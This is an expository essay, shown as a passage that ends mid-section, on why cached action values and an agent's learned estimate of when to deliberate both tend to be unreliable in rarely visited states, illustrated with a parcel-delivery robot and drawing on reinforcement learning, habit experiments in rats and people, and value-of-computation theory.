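# Why cached values and the decision to rethink them can fail together in rarely visited states

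## Cached values, fresh planning and the choice between them

An animal, person or machine that learns from experience can choose what to do in two ways. It can look up a stored estimate of how good each action is, or it can work out each action's likely consequences afresh. Looking up is quicker, but a stored estimate goes wrong when circumstances change after it was formed. Working out the consequences takes longer but can take those changes into account. An agent that can do both needs some way to tell when the stored estimate is good enough and when to work out the consequences again, and that judgement usually depends on something else it has learned and stored.

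This arrangement may fail in situations the agent seldom meets, because both the stored estimate and the agent's judgement about when to rethink it may be at their worst there. If both fail, the agent acts on an outdated estimate without reconsidering it. This argument draws on reinforcement learning (the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn which actions bring reward), experiments on habit in rats and people, and work by economists and philosophers on limited rationality. No single publication seems to state the whole argument, so its premises need checking one at a time.

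### A robot that learned to stop for a charge

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a town. Its *state* is its situation as the robot represents it: the corner where it stands, the charge left in its battery and the parcel on board. If a road closes and the robot does not record the closure, its state stays the same.

A *policy* is a choice of action for every state. In Dolan and Dayan's review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), the learner's task is to find the policy that brings the most reward over the long run, and a reward's worth depends on the agent's present needs. Water, for example, is worth more to a thirsty animal. The *value* of a state or an action is the reward the agent can expect from that point on. Kool et al. (2018) use the standard definition, "expected discounted return", which adds up all later rewards and gives distant ones less weight. The robot's trips are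 short enough that this report leaves out the discount.

The robot earns 10 points for each parcel it delivers. It earns half a point a minute on average, so every extra minute on the road loses it half a point. At one junction, it has one parcel left and a low battery. If it drives straight on, it has a 50% chance of reaching the customer before the battery runs out, so driving on is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. If it turns off to a charging station, it loses four minutes, or 2 points, but is certain to deliver, so the detour is worth 10 − 2 = 8 points.

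Charging earns no points, so the detour has only *instrumental value*, which comes entirely from the delivery it makes possible. After enough trips, the robot has nevertheless stored the number 8 for "turn off here" and 5 for "drive on", so it turns off. These numbers are *cached values*, stored estimates of how good an action is that the agent uses without recalculating them.

Then the station shuts. The detour now takes the robot to a locked gate, uses up the last of the charge and leaves the parcel undelivered, so it is worth −2, but its cached value is still 8. A cached value is *stale* if it was right when the agent learned it but is wrong now because the world or the goal has changed. Each time the robot follows this stale value, it gets −2 instead of the 5 it could have had, a loss of 7 points.

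### Looking up against working out

The term "caching" in this sense comes from *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005), which models how the brain divides the work of choosing. A cached value is a single number that sums up everything an action will eventually lead to. It takes little computation to use, but it doesn't record the reasons behind it. If an action has a value of 8 because it leads to a charging station, the number contains no reference to the station, so news about the station cannot change it.

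Experience can change the cached value. In the simplest learning rules, which Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) describe in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, the agent compares the result with what it expected and shifts the cached value by a fraction of the difference. If that fraction is one tenth and the detour counts as a single step, the first wasted trip brings −2 against an expected 8, and the cached value falls by 1 to 7. Three more wasted trips lower it to 6.1, 5.29 and then 4.56. The detour looks worse than driving on only after the fourth trip, and by then the robot has lost 28 points.

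How long a caching learner takes to unlearn a choice depends on how often it visits the state. A robot that reaches this junction with a low battery every day unlearns the detour in four days, while one that does so once a year needs four years. Longer chains of actions take longer still, because a caching learner uses the stored value of the next state to estimate everything that follows, so a bad outcome has to lower the values of later states before it can affect earlier choices.

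In planning, or *deliberation*, the agent searches forward through a model of the world each time it has to choose, instead of relying on a stored summary. The model records which actions lead to which states and what rewards those states give. If the station is deleted from the robot's map, the next calculation at the junction gives 5 for driving on and −2 for the alternative, so the robot drives on immediately, without any wasted trips. It adapts just as quickly when its goal changes.

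Planning has weaknesses too. It adjusts to a change in the world only once the model includes that change, so a planner with an old map heads for the locked gate as confidently as an agent acting on habit. Planning is also slow, and Daw and colleagues point out that a search through many steps has to take shortcuts, such as exploring only some of the branches, so errors build up with each step. In a long chain, the cached value can be more accurate. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever system's estimate is more certain, which helps only if the agent judges that certainty accurately.

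Planning does not always increase reward either, even when the model is right. Kool and colleagues simulated a task commonly used to tell planners from habit-followers. A first choice leads to one of two second-stage states, 70 per cent of the time to the usual one, and the choices there are rewarded with probabilities that drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75. The simulated agents ranged from pure caching to pure planning. Across every setting of learning rate and of randomness in choice, relying more on planning made almost no difference to the reward earned. When the researchers designed a version in which planning did increase reward, human participants planned more without being told to. People thus seem to have some sense of when planning is worthwhile, at least in a task that they repeat many times within a session.

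### The devaluation test

A habit and a plan usually produce the same behavior. The robot turns at the junction whether it is reading a stored value of 8 or has just worked out that charging is worthwhile. Psychologists separate the two by changing the value of the outcome and watching what the subject does before it can learn from the change.

In the typical experiment, as Daw and colleagues describe it, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then go to a food tray for a pellet. The experimenters next make the pellets unappealing, either by feeding the rats on them until they are full or by pairing them with illness. Then the rats get the lever back, but no pellets arrive during the test. If a rat received a pellet it no longer wanted, it could learn during the test that pressing was now pointless, and the cached value of pressing would start to fall. Without pellets, a drop in pressing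 can only come from the rat combining its existing knowledge that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

After a food loses its value, rats with moderate training press a lever for it less, while rats with extensive training keep pressing as before. Dolan and Dayan review an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues in which people behaved in much the same way, adjusting after a little training but not after a great deal. However, rats stayed sensitive to the change even after extensive training when they had two different actions that earned two different foods. Going to the tray, the last step before the food, also seems to stay sensitive, though Daw and colleagues call the evidence for this less persuasive.

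Drummond and Niv (2024) give the everyday example of taking a wrong turn towards an old address after moving house. They add that habits are not irrational and can be closely tied to context. Someone walking home out of habit can still turn left at the correct corner, and the habit exists because it used to lead to good results.

Giving the robot a bigger battery is the closest equivalent to feeding the rat until it is full. The station is still open and charging still works, but the robot no longer needs the charge, so the detour only wastes four minutes. If an observer fits the battery, updates the robot's model of its own range and puts it back at the junction, its first turn will show whether it is using cached values or planning afresh.

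These results show that a stored value can keep steering behaviour after the reason for it is gone. But the lapses came after heavy practice, in situations the animals knew extremely well, so the results are, if anything, evidence against the idea that this happens most in rare situations. Supporting that idea would take different evidence.

### What a moment's thought is worth

Since neither method is always better, the agent must decide, before choosing an action, whether to rely on its cached values or deliberate. The part of the agent that decides this is its *metacontroller*. The standard measure of what it should track is the *value of computation*, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) trace the idea back to separate 1968 papers by Matheson and by the statistician I. J. Good,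 who wanted to use it to control a chess program's search.

In words, the value of computation is the expected value of the action that the agent would choose after deliberating, minus that of the action it would choose now, minus the cost of deliberating, with both actions judged by the later estimates. In symbols:

VOC = E[ Q′(a′) − Q′(a) ] − c

Here a is the action that looks best now, a′ is the action that will look best after deliberation, Q′ denotes the agent's estimates after deliberation, c is the cost, and E averages over the possible results of deliberation.

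Suppose that deliberating at the junction means querying the depot's list of open stations and working out both routes afresh. This takes 24 seconds, which loses 0.2 points at half a point a minute. Suppose also that the station has a one in ten chance of having shut since the last visit. If it is still open, the robot turns off as it would have done anyway, and the check gains nothing. If it has shut, the robot drives on instead, which gains 5 − (−2) = 7 points. The value of computation is 0.1 × 7 − 0.2 = 0.5 points, so the robot should check.

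The calculation works only if it values both choices using the later estimates. If the robot compared the new choice at its new value (5) with the old choice at its old value (8), finding the station shut would look like a loss of 3 points, and the robot would have reason never to check. But the detour was already worth −2 before the robot looked at the list, and checking let it find out in time to avoid the detour.

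Thinking is therefore useful only when it might change the choice. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) gives the general form for game-playing programs. If the current best move has value α, the expected benefit of examining another move is the integral of (x − α)p(x) over all x above α, where p(x) is the probability density of that move's value after the examination. Results below α add nothing because the program would play the same move regardless. The robot, by contrast, is examining its current favourite, so only a result below 5 would make it switch.

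The benefit of deliberation also limits how much of it is sensible. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. If the robot can only find out whether the station is open, perfect information is worth 0.7 points and each check subtracts 0.2, so the best policy makes at most 3.5 checks on average.

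Whether the robot should check depends heavily on the chance that something has changed. It should check if the chance is 10 per cent, but at 2 per cent the value of computation is 0.02 × 7 − 0.2 = −0.06, so it should act at once. The break-even point is 0.2 / 7, a little under 3 per cent. A robot that puts the chance at 2 per cent when it is really 10 per cent will skip a check worth half a point every time it comes to the junction.

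### Deciding how to decide

That number has to come from somewhere, which raises an old difficulty. Working out whether to think is itself thinking and takes time and effort, so the agent may first need to work out whether that is worthwhile. Lipman (1991) shows how repeating this question leads to an infinite regress; the working paper behind his article was titled "How to Decide How to Decide How to...". The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, treats the regress as one of two basic puzzles for any theory of rational choice by agents with limited minds.

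In general, the higher levels of the regress do not take less computation, so the regress does not fade out. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), the states and actions to consider multiply at each higher level, so doing one level perfectly requires a great deal of computation at the level above. The formal treatment shows why by making deliberation a decision problem of its own, in which the states are the agent's possible beliefs and the actions are the computations it could run. Under the rule given in *Learning to select computations* (2017), the agent stops when no computation has positive value. Solving this problem exactly means planning over all the ways the agent's beliefs might develop.

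*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) proves that deciding exactly when planning is worthwhile is only polynomially harder than the original planning problem, meaning that the extra work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size rather than exponentially. This is reassuring in theory but little help to a robot at a junction, because working out whether to plan takes more computation than planning itself. The paper concludes that the optimal version is impractical.

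Practical agents therefore approximate the value of computation. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, valued each step of a search as if it were the last one the program would take. They showed that this assumption does not hold in general, but their Othello program still soundly beat a standard search that used the same evaluation function. Russell extended the method but found his own formula "not that easy to evaluate on the fly", so the program used precomputed tables and statistics from earlier games. Against the standard search looking six moves ahead, it won six games to two while examining about a sixtieth as many positions. Eight games is a small sample, but the large saving in positions suggests that a rough estimate of the value of computation can be worth having in a domain where the statistics fit.

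Brains probably take shortcuts as well. *Deciding How To Decide* (Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, 2015) raises the regress problem and suggests two stand-ins. The average rate of reward could stand in for what the agent gives up while it thinks, since the two are roughly equal. "Controllability" could stand in for the benefit of thinking, and one simple measure of it is the gap between the best available option and the average one. If all the options are about equally good, choosing carefully gains little.

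The second stand-in has a problem when applied to the robot. The robot's stored values are 8 and 5, which average 6.5, so the gap between the higher value and the average is 1.5. After the station shuts, the true values are −2 and 5, which average 1.5, so the true gap is 3.5. Careful choice now matters more than twice as much as before, but the robot still computes a gap of 1.5 because it uses the same stored values that it needs to reconsider.

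Whatever the shortcut, the agent ends up with a learned, stored guess at the value of computation in a given state, called here the *deliberation estimate*. Language models can acquire something like it through training. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a method that rewards a model's written reasoning for making the correct answer more likely and penalizes its length, after which the model reasons briefly on easy problems and at length on hard ones. The regress stops because the agent does not deliberate about whether its deliberation estimate is right. The estimate is then another cached value and can be wrong in the same ways. A *joint failure* occurs when the cached value of an action is wrong and the metacontroller does not deliberate.

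### When a means becomes an end

*Terminalization* is the process by which something valued as a means comes to be pursued as an end, and it can happen when nobody rechecks the means. The robot with the new battery is a small instance. It began stopping at the station in order to deliver parcels, and it still stops there although it no longer needs to. The post *Value systematization*, which discusses how values become coherent, defines strategies as having only instrumental value and adds that an agent will typically discard them once they are no longer useful. But the agent needs some occasion to notice that a strategy has become useless. In a LessWrong discussion under the heading *In practice minds mostly seem to converge on quite similar latents*, one suggestion is that instrumental values may be cached, which could lead to inconsistency. The robot pursues charging as an end only in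 a limited sense, since it has no attachment to the station and enough wasted detours would end the habit. But like an agent that wants charging for its own sake, it pursues charging whether or not charging leads to anything. This continues until experience or deliberation corrects the stored value, which may take a long time in a state that the agent reaches once a year.

The argument that the two stored estimates fail together needs four premises:

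1. Cached values are least reliable in the states that the agent seldom visits.
2. The deliberation estimate is least reliable in those states too. If it were sound there, the robot would know to check the list at exactly the junctions where its file is out of date.
3. The error in the deliberation estimate runs towards not deliberating. An error the other way would cost the robot 24 seconds at the junction and would usually expose the stale value.
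4. The resulting failures matter, which is not obvious, because states that an agent rarely visits contribute little to its average performance.

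## Why cached values are least reliable in rarely visited states

A cached value can be wrong in a rarely visited state because it is *undertrained* or because it is *stale*, and the two are easy to confuse. An undertrained value is inaccurate because the agent has had too little experience of the state, while a stale value was once accurate but no longer is. More visits fix undertraining if the environment stays the same, but if the environment changes, even a value based on a thousand visits can quickly go stale. The robot's cached value of 8 for the charging detour was adequately trained but became stale when the station shut.

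### Too few samples

While the station is open, the detour always brings 8 points, so a single trip is enough to learn its value. Driving on brings either 10 points or nothing, with equal chances, so a single trip is not enough to learn its average value of 5.

Suppose the robot stores the average of its results so far. If each result has variance σ² and the results are independent, the sum of n results has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n. Each result of driving on lies 5 points from the mean, so σ² is 25 and the standard deviation of the average is 5/√n. That is 5 points after one trip, 2.5 after four and 0.5 after a hundred.

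An error of this kind does harm only if it reverses the robot's choice. After one attempt at driving on, the robot has an even chance of having stored 10, which is higher than the detour's 8. After four attempts, the average exceeds 8 only if all four succeeded, a chance of 1 in 16. After twenty attempts, the chance is about 1 in 800. Collecting twenty results would take three weeks if the robot drove on at this junction every day, and twenty years if it did so once a year.

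An agent can allow for this by counting how often it has tried each option. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) model boredom as a pull towards options the agent can still learn about. They represent that pull with a standard bonus of √(2 ln n / nᵢ), where n is the total number of trials and nᵢ is the number of times the agent has tried option i. After 10,000 trials, an option tried once has a bonus of 4.3 and one tried 100 times has a bonus of 0.43. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the count, as the error of an average does. But if the next 10,000 trials all go to other options, the bonus of the option tried 100 times rises only from 0.43 to 0.45. The formula therefore accounts for undertraining but barely for staleness, since 100 old results lower the bonus almost as much as 100 recent ones.

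*Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced three test environments in which agents encounter some situations far more often than others. In one, an agent must learn to deal with 50 objects whose frequencies follow a steep power law. If frequency fell as one over an object's rank, the most common object would make up 22 per cent of encounters and the rarest 0.4 per cent. The paper notes that researchers usually score agents under the same frequencies they trained on, which gives rare situations little weight. With frequencies like these, an agent that failed on the ten rarest objects and succeeded on the other forty would score 95 per cent, against 80 per cent if every object counted equally. *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments* (2025) uses two tasks from this family, including a grid world in which the agent must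 find a target object. The objects in the grid world keep their positions during trials, so the difficulty comes much more from scarce experience than from outdated experience.

Averaging all past results works well when data are scarce but adapts slowly to change. If the robot has averaged 100 detours at 8 points when the station shuts, each wasted trip is one result among more than a hundred, and it takes 43 of them to pull the average below 5. The rule in the previous section, which shifts the value by a fixed tenth of each surprise, needs only four. But a value learned this way stays as noisy as an average of 19 results, however many visits the robot makes. Designers must therefore balance undertraining against staleness when they choose the size of the shift, usually with one setting for busy and quiet junctions alike.

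### Right once, wrong now

How likely is it that a cached value has gone out of date since the agent last used it? Suppose that in each time step the agent visits the state with probability p, its *visit frequency*, and that something relevant to the state's value changes with probability c, independently of the visits. Now take a moment when the agent arrives, and look back from it one step at a time. Most steps contain neither a visit nor a change. Sooner or later there is a step that contains one or the other. If it is a visit, the agent has already experienced the world as it now is. If it is a change, the agent has not. Leaving aside the very rare steps that contain both, the chance that the change comes up first is

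c / (c + p)

Summing over the possible gaps since the last visit gives the same answer. The last visit was k steps ago with probability p(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, and nothing has changed in those k steps with probability (1 − c)ᵏ. Multiplying these and summing over k gives almost exactly p/(c + p), the probability that nothing has changed since the last visit.

Suppose a relevant change occurs once every 10,000 steps on average. The chance that a change has occurred since the agent's last visit is about 1 per cent for a state it visits every 100 steps on average, and about 91 per cent for one it visits every 100,000 steps. These chances don't depend on how well the agent learns, and it may have learned both values perfectly when it last visited.

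The result also shows when the robot should check the depot's list of open stations. Checking was worthwhile if the chance of a closure was above 0.2/7, or 1 in 35. Setting c/(c + p) equal to 1/35 gives p = 34c. If closures happen once in 10,000 steps, the robot should therefore check at junctions it visits less than about once in 300 steps and act immediately at busier ones.

The derivation relies on assumptions that may not hold. Changes can undo themselves. If the station opens and shuts again at the same rate, an even number of changes leaves the cached value right, and the chance that it is wrong in the rarest state falls from 91 per cent to 48 per cent. Visits may also bunch together. If the robot passes a junction ten times in one week and then stays away for a year, nine of the ten visits come soon after the previous one, when the cached value has had little time to go out of date.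 But the formula understates the risk when visits and changes tend to happen together. Agents often reach an unusual state because something has changed, as when a flood closes the main road and sends the robot down a lane it seldom uses, which may be flooded too.

One visit seldom corrects a stale value, either. If the learner shifts its estimate by a fraction a of each error, a share (1 − a)ᵏ of the error remains after k visits. When a is 0.1, 90 per cent of the error remains after one visit and about half after seven, and it takes 22 visits to get below 10 per cent. A state that comes up every 100,000 steps takes more than two million steps to be visited 22 times, during which the world will have changed about 220 times.

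Staleness and slow repair combine neatly. The chance that the agent has fitted in exactly k visits since the latest change is c/(c + p) times [p/(c + p)]ᵏ. Multiplying by the share of the error that survives k visits and summing over k gives the average share of the latest change's error that is still in the stored value when the agent arrives:

c / (c + ap)

A learner with a learning rate of one tenth is therefore as far behind as one that makes a tenth as many visits and learns everything from each.

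| Average gap between visits | Chance of a change since the last visit | Average share of the latest change's error still stored (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 steps | 9% | 50% |
| 10,000 steps | 50% | 91% |
| 100,000 steps | 91% | 99% |

These shares apply to a value that the agent corrects directly. Correction is much slower along a chain of actions. Suppose three states lead up to the locked gate and the error is 10 points. In the simplest learner, the last state's value moves by 1 point on the first trip, the middle state's by 0.1 on the second, and the first state's by 0.01 on the third. Kool and colleagues gave their simulated caching learner a standard remedy, which passes part of each surprise straight back to the states that led to it. The setting they mainly used halves the surprise with each step back, so the first state's value would move by 0.25 points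 on the first trip. That is much faster but still a small part of a 10-point error, and the agent may not return to a rare state for a year.

### When one network serves every state

Up to this point each state has had its own stored number, like a row in a table, and a mistake in one row has left the others alone. An agent with far more states than it could list has to compute its values from a smaller set of adjustable numbers, such as the strengths of the connections in a neural network, called weights. An update in one state then alters the values of many others. Making one state's estimate more accurate generally makes another's less so, and the designer has to settle which errors matter most. The usual objective is the mean squared value error:

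VE = Σ μ(s) [ v(s) − v̂(s) ]²

Here v(s) is the true value of state s, v̂(s) is the estimate, the sum runs over all states, and μ(s) is the *training weight*, which sets how much an error in s counts. Designers usually set μ(s) to the share of time the agent spends in s. Training the network on each state as the agent meets it produces the same weighting automatically, because common states supply more of the examples.

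Suppose the robot stores a single value for "turn off to charge" at two junctions. At the main junction, which accounts for 99 visits in 100, turning off is worth 8 points. At a back lane, where the station is much further away, it is worth 2. Training minimises the squared error weighted by visit frequency, and the value that does this is the weighted mean, 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 2 = 7.94. This estimate is off by 0.06 points at the main junction and by 5.94 at the back lane, so the errors are in inverse proportion to the visit frequencies. If driving on is worth 5 at both places, the robot turns off at the back lane and loses 3 points each time. Further training will not help, because 7.94 already minimises the weighted error.

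The same distortion arises naturally in a standard teaching example. A walker starts in the middle of 1,000 numbered positions and jumps up to 100 places left or right at random, losing a point if it falls off the left end and gaining one if it falls off the right. The learner stores one value for each block of 100 positions. In the leftmost block, the walker visits position 100 more than three times as often as position 1, so the stored value is weighted towards position 100 and is too high for positions near the left edge.

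Rarely visited states remain undertrained even in a network with enough capacity to fit every state. Such a network doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy in rare states to fit common ones, but each training example changes the weights only slightly, and rare states supply few examples.

A designer could give rare states more weight in training, for instance by oversampling them, but this can make the value estimates unstable. Many learners estimate a state's value partly from their own estimate for the next state. For simple networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, this procedure is proven to converge if updates follow the agent's own visit frequencies. Under other frequencies, the estimates can grow without limit. Designers therefore have a technical reason, as well as convenience, for letting common states dominate training.

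The weighted error is also an imperfect guide to what the agent will do. The agent uses values to choose actions, so a large error does no harm if the best action still ranks highest. If the shared number had been 4.9 instead of 7.94, it would still have been 2.9 points too high for the back lane, but the robot would have correctly driven on there. Poor values in rare states make poor choices more likely, but not certain.

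### Whether replay makes up for missing visits

An agent can update a state's value without visiting it, by going over remembered or imagined experience while idle and learning from it as if it were happening. Agrawal and colleagues explain cognitive fatigue as a signal that time spent on such offline processing would now be worth more than continuing the task. They point out that mental simulation can improve later choices without any new information, by bringing out consequences of what the agent already knows. Rats seem to do something similar. Certain cells in the hippocampus fire when a rat is at a particular place, and during pauses and sleep these cells fire in sequences that trace routes through places where the rat is not.

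A robot parked at the depot overnight could therefore delete the shut station from its map and rework the value of every junction, including those it sees once a year. Whether it would get round to them depends on how it spends the night. The theory of replay on which Agrawal and colleagues build gives an answer by asking how much extra reward each replayed update would bring, which turns out to be a product:

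value of an update = gain × need

Gain is how much an update improves the expected reward per visit to a state by changing what the agent chooses there. For an agent that always takes the action that looks best, gain is zero if the update leaves its choice unchanged. Need is the number of times the agent can expect to be in the state in future, with distant visits counting for less.

At a junction where the station has shut, the update replaces an action worth −2 with one worth 5, a gain of 7. If the robot comes there once a year, the need for that junction over the next thirty days is 30/365 of a visit, so the update is worth about 0.6 points. At a junction the robot passes daily, an update that improves the choice by only half a point is worth 15. That is 26 times as much, although the mistake is one fourteenth the size.

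In simulations of this theory, the modellers gave the agent 20 replay steps at the start and end of each run through a maze. They also gave every update a minimum gain of 10⁻¹⁰, as a token allowance for the possibility that the environment had changed. Because that allowance is the same for every state, need alone decides the replay order once the agent knows of no errors, and rarely visited states come last. The derivation of c/(c + p) suggests an allowance that grows with the chance that a state has changed since the last visit. Multiplying that chance by the visit frequency gives a priority of cp/(c + p). On the figures used above, a state visited every 100 steps would have about 11 times the priority of one visited every 100,000, compared with 1,000 times under the uniform allowance. Some neglect of rarely visited states is therefore a sensible use of limited time, but much less than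 the uniform allowance produces.

The gain from replaying common states runs out as the agent learns, because replaying a state whose value is already correct changes nothing. In simulations of planning in randomly generated tasks with 1,000 states, updating along the agent's own likely paths improved behaviour faster at first than spreading updates evenly, but slower in the long run, because the agent kept revising values that were already right. With 10,000 states and only one possible outcome for each action, the early advantage was large and lasted a long time. An agent with spare time in a small, stable world will eventually update the values of its rare states, but in a large or changing world, new errors keep turning up in the common states and take priority over the rare ones again.

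A planner may update most states only a few times. In a simulated racetrack with 9,115 reachable states, a planner that updated only the states it passed through on practice laps updated about 80 per cent of them no more than ten times each, and some 290 not at all. It still found a near-optimal route with half the updates that full sweeps of the track needed, because only 599 of the states lie on any optimal route. Most of the states it neglected are off those routes, so the neglect does no harm unless the car skids into one of them.

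Replay also can't correct for changes the agent hasn't recorded, however much spare time there is, because it only reworks what the agent has stored. If the robot has no record that the station shut, replaying the detour repeats an old success and confirms the value of 8.

### Where the premise gives way

Staleness depends on the ratio of c, the rate of relevant changes, to p, the rate of visits. Suppose the value of a junction depends on where a river runs, and rivers move once in ten million steps. Even if the robot comes there only every 100,000 steps, the chance of a relevant change since its last visit is 1 per cent, the same as for the busy junction with the unreliable station. A rarely visited state may be undertrained, but its value does not go stale if the reasons behind it never change. Change could also be more common in places the robot visits often, since busy streets have more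 roadworks and more shops opening and closing than quiet lanes do. If c rose in exact proportion to p, every state would be equally likely to be stale, and cached values would be less reliable in rarely visited states only because of undertraining. How closely c and p rise together will differ between environments and has to be measured, because the formula does not determine it.

Sharing features between states helps when a change applies everywhere but can harm when the change is local, because rare states have too little weight in training to correct the shared value. Suppose a robot values every charging detour through one feature, "station ahead", so that what it learns at a busy junction also applies to a quiet one it has not seen for a year. If the company that runs the stations closes them all, four wasted trips to the busy junction correct the value everywhere. But if only the busy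 junction's station has shut, the same four trips lower the shared value from 8 to 4.56, and the robot then drives past a working station at the quiet junction and loses 3 points.

Cached values can also be badly outdated in common states. After four wasted trips, the robot has learned to drive on at the junction it passes every day. If the station then reopens, the detour is worth 8 again, but its cached value is 4.56 against 5 for driving on. The robot therefore never turns off to discover the change, and loses 3 points a day indefinitely. The formula still applies if p stands for how often the agent takes the *action*. When p is zero, c/(c + p) is 1. An agent will eventually discover the change if it sometimes tries its second-best option or gives a bonus to options it has not tried lately. Without such exploration, pessimistic errors last much longer than optimistic ones, because the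 agent acts on optimistic errors and so discovers them. The premise should therefore refer to rarely *sampled* choices, which include neglected options in common states.

A change of goal makes every affected value stale at once, in common and rare states alike. When the robot gets its bigger battery, the detour becomes pointless both at the junction it passed an hour ago and at the one it last saw in spring. The common state's value is just as wrong for the first few visits, but the robot may take years to make that many visits to the rare state.

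Long practice raises a different difficulty, because heavily trained animals in the devaluation experiments kept working for food they no longer wanted, which looks like a failure concentrated in the most familiar state. Dolan and Dayan describe findings that rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that supports habits, stay sensitive to the outcome's worth even after extended training. Training therefore does not seem to erase the animal's knowledge of what the lever brings. Practice gives the cached value control over behaviour. That value is also stale in lightly trained rats, but they do not rely on it.

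So the experiments do not count against the claim that cached values are worst in rare states, but they do bear on how the agent responds. Dolan and Dayan also describe early maze studies in which rats paused at choice points and looked back and forth between the options. Rats that did this more were better learners. The rats looked back and forth less as a maze became familiar, which researchers took as a sign that they were searching a mental map less. If agents in general deliberate most where they have least experience, their cached values will be worst in the states where they are least inclined to trust them.

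## Why the deliberation estimate is least trained in the same states

An agent that learns when to think stores a guess at the value of computation in each state, called the deliberation estimate. This estimate helps it tell when its habits may be unreliable. The agent learns the estimate from experience, so it may have little to learn from in states it rarely visits.

### Learning when thinking pays

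An agent learns what deliberation is worth by deliberating, working out how much the decision improved, subtracting a penalty for deliberating, and recording the result along with some features of the situation. After enough repetitions, it can fit a function that predicts the result from the features alone.

The robot can measure the improvement immediately. Once it has queried the list of open stations, it has up-to-date values for the route it was about to take and the route it now prefers. It records −0.2 points for a check that finds the station open and 6.8 for one that finds it shut. With one closure in ten, these results average 0.5 points, which is the value of computation at this junction.

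The robot can also compare trips on which it checked with trips on which it didn't. Unchecked trips bring 8 points nine times in ten and −2 otherwise, an average of 7.0. Checked trips bring 8 points nine times in ten and 5 otherwise, minus the points deducted for checking, an average of 7.5, so the difference is again 0.5. The robot needs experience of both kinds of trip to make this comparison, but it doesn't need to keep track of what it would have done.

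People may learn in much the same way. Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, argue that there is often no time to work out whether mental effort is worthwhile before a reflex takes over, so the brain learns to predict it. Their Learned Value of Control model applies to cognitive control, the effort of overriding an automatic response. For a single kind of effort with intensity c, the predicted value is

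LVOC = w₀ + Σ wₖ fₖ + v c + Σ uₖ fₖ c − cost(c) − w_T T

Here the fₖ are features of the situation, such as the colour of a word on a screen, T is the response time, and the w's, v and u's are learned weights. The weights uₖ matter most for choosing how much effort to exert. A positive uₖ means that effort is more valuable when feature k is present. For the robot, c would be 1 if it checks and 0 if it doesn't, and the features might be its battery charge and the number of days since its last visit.

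After each experience, the model uses Bayes' rule to update a probability distribution over the weights. In simple cases this is linear regression on all past experience. To choose an effort level, the model draws two sets of weights from the distribution, averages them and picks the level with the highest predicted value. When the distribution is wide, the draws vary more, so the model will sometimes choose an effort level that would not be worthwhile under the distribution's mean weights.

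Lieder and colleagues tested the model on five published experiments. In the first, people searched for a letter T among three Ls, each letter inside a coloured circle. During training the T was always in the green circle, and people learned to look there first. When the T began to appear in any of the four circles, they were slower to find it outside the green circle and gradually dropped the habit. The model predicted this pattern with no parameters fitted to the data, and far outperformed two simpler learning rules. But it did not accurately capture both the slow learning and the rapid unlearning, because its updating rule is correct only for an unchanging environment. Lieder and colleagues suggest adding a way to discount old experience. A stored estimate of what effort is worth can therefore become outdated, as a cached value can.

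In three of the other experiments, people named a colour while ignoring something that suggested a different answer, such as the word "red" printed in green. They were faster and more accurate when the colour signalled a cash reward, and they handled conflicts better when the word or colour was one that usually appeared with a conflict. The model reproduced these effects, though not always their size. In one case it predicted a difference of 7 milliseconds, but people showed a difference of 27. The fifth experiment used pictures of animals to test whether the learning carries over to new cases.

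These tasks involve efforts of attention that last less than a second, so they differ greatly from planning a route. *How do people learn how to plan?* (Jain, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) applied the same learning principle to planning. Its 39 participants solved 31 route problems. Before choosing one of six paths, they could click on any location to reveal the gain or loss there, losing one point per click. Each click is a visible step of planning. A model that learned the value of each click from 56 features matched the average learning curve closely, but it was poor at learning when to stop. It found the best strategy 11.8 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people, mostly because it kept clicking long after people would have acted. Adding a separate decision about whether to continue improved the match.

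Researchers still disagree about how people learn how much to plan. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) compares learners that estimate the value of planning with learners that adjust their planning habits directly. Some learners of each type also receive an internal reward for finding valuable information. This reward could speed up learning, but it too arrives only when the person plans.

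Machines can learn the same trade-off from ordinary reward. In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (2017), a metacontroller learns how many steps of internal simulation to run before acting, and it runs fewer as the penalty per step rises. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) analyses agents that can take "thought actions", which change the agent's internal state but not the world. Such an agent stops thinking when the gain in value from one more step no longer makes up for the delay. It needs no separate deliberation estimate, because its learned choice between thinking and acting already determines when it deliberates.

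### Few samples and rare gains

The deliberation estimate learns from the same stream of states as the cached values, so common states also dominate its training. Suppose a single estimate serves two junctions, one that the robot passes every 100 steps and another that it passes every 100,000, and that stations shut once in 10,000 steps. The chance of a closure since the last visit is then about 1 per cent at the busy junction and 91 per cent at the quiet one. A check is worth 0.01 × 7 − 0.2 = −0.13 points at the busy junction and about 6.2 at the quiet one. Weighted by visits, the best single estimate is −0.12, so the robot checks at neither junction and loses an average of about 6.2 points on each visit to the quiet one. If the busy junction were the one worth checking, the same averaging would make the robot check too often at the quiet one.

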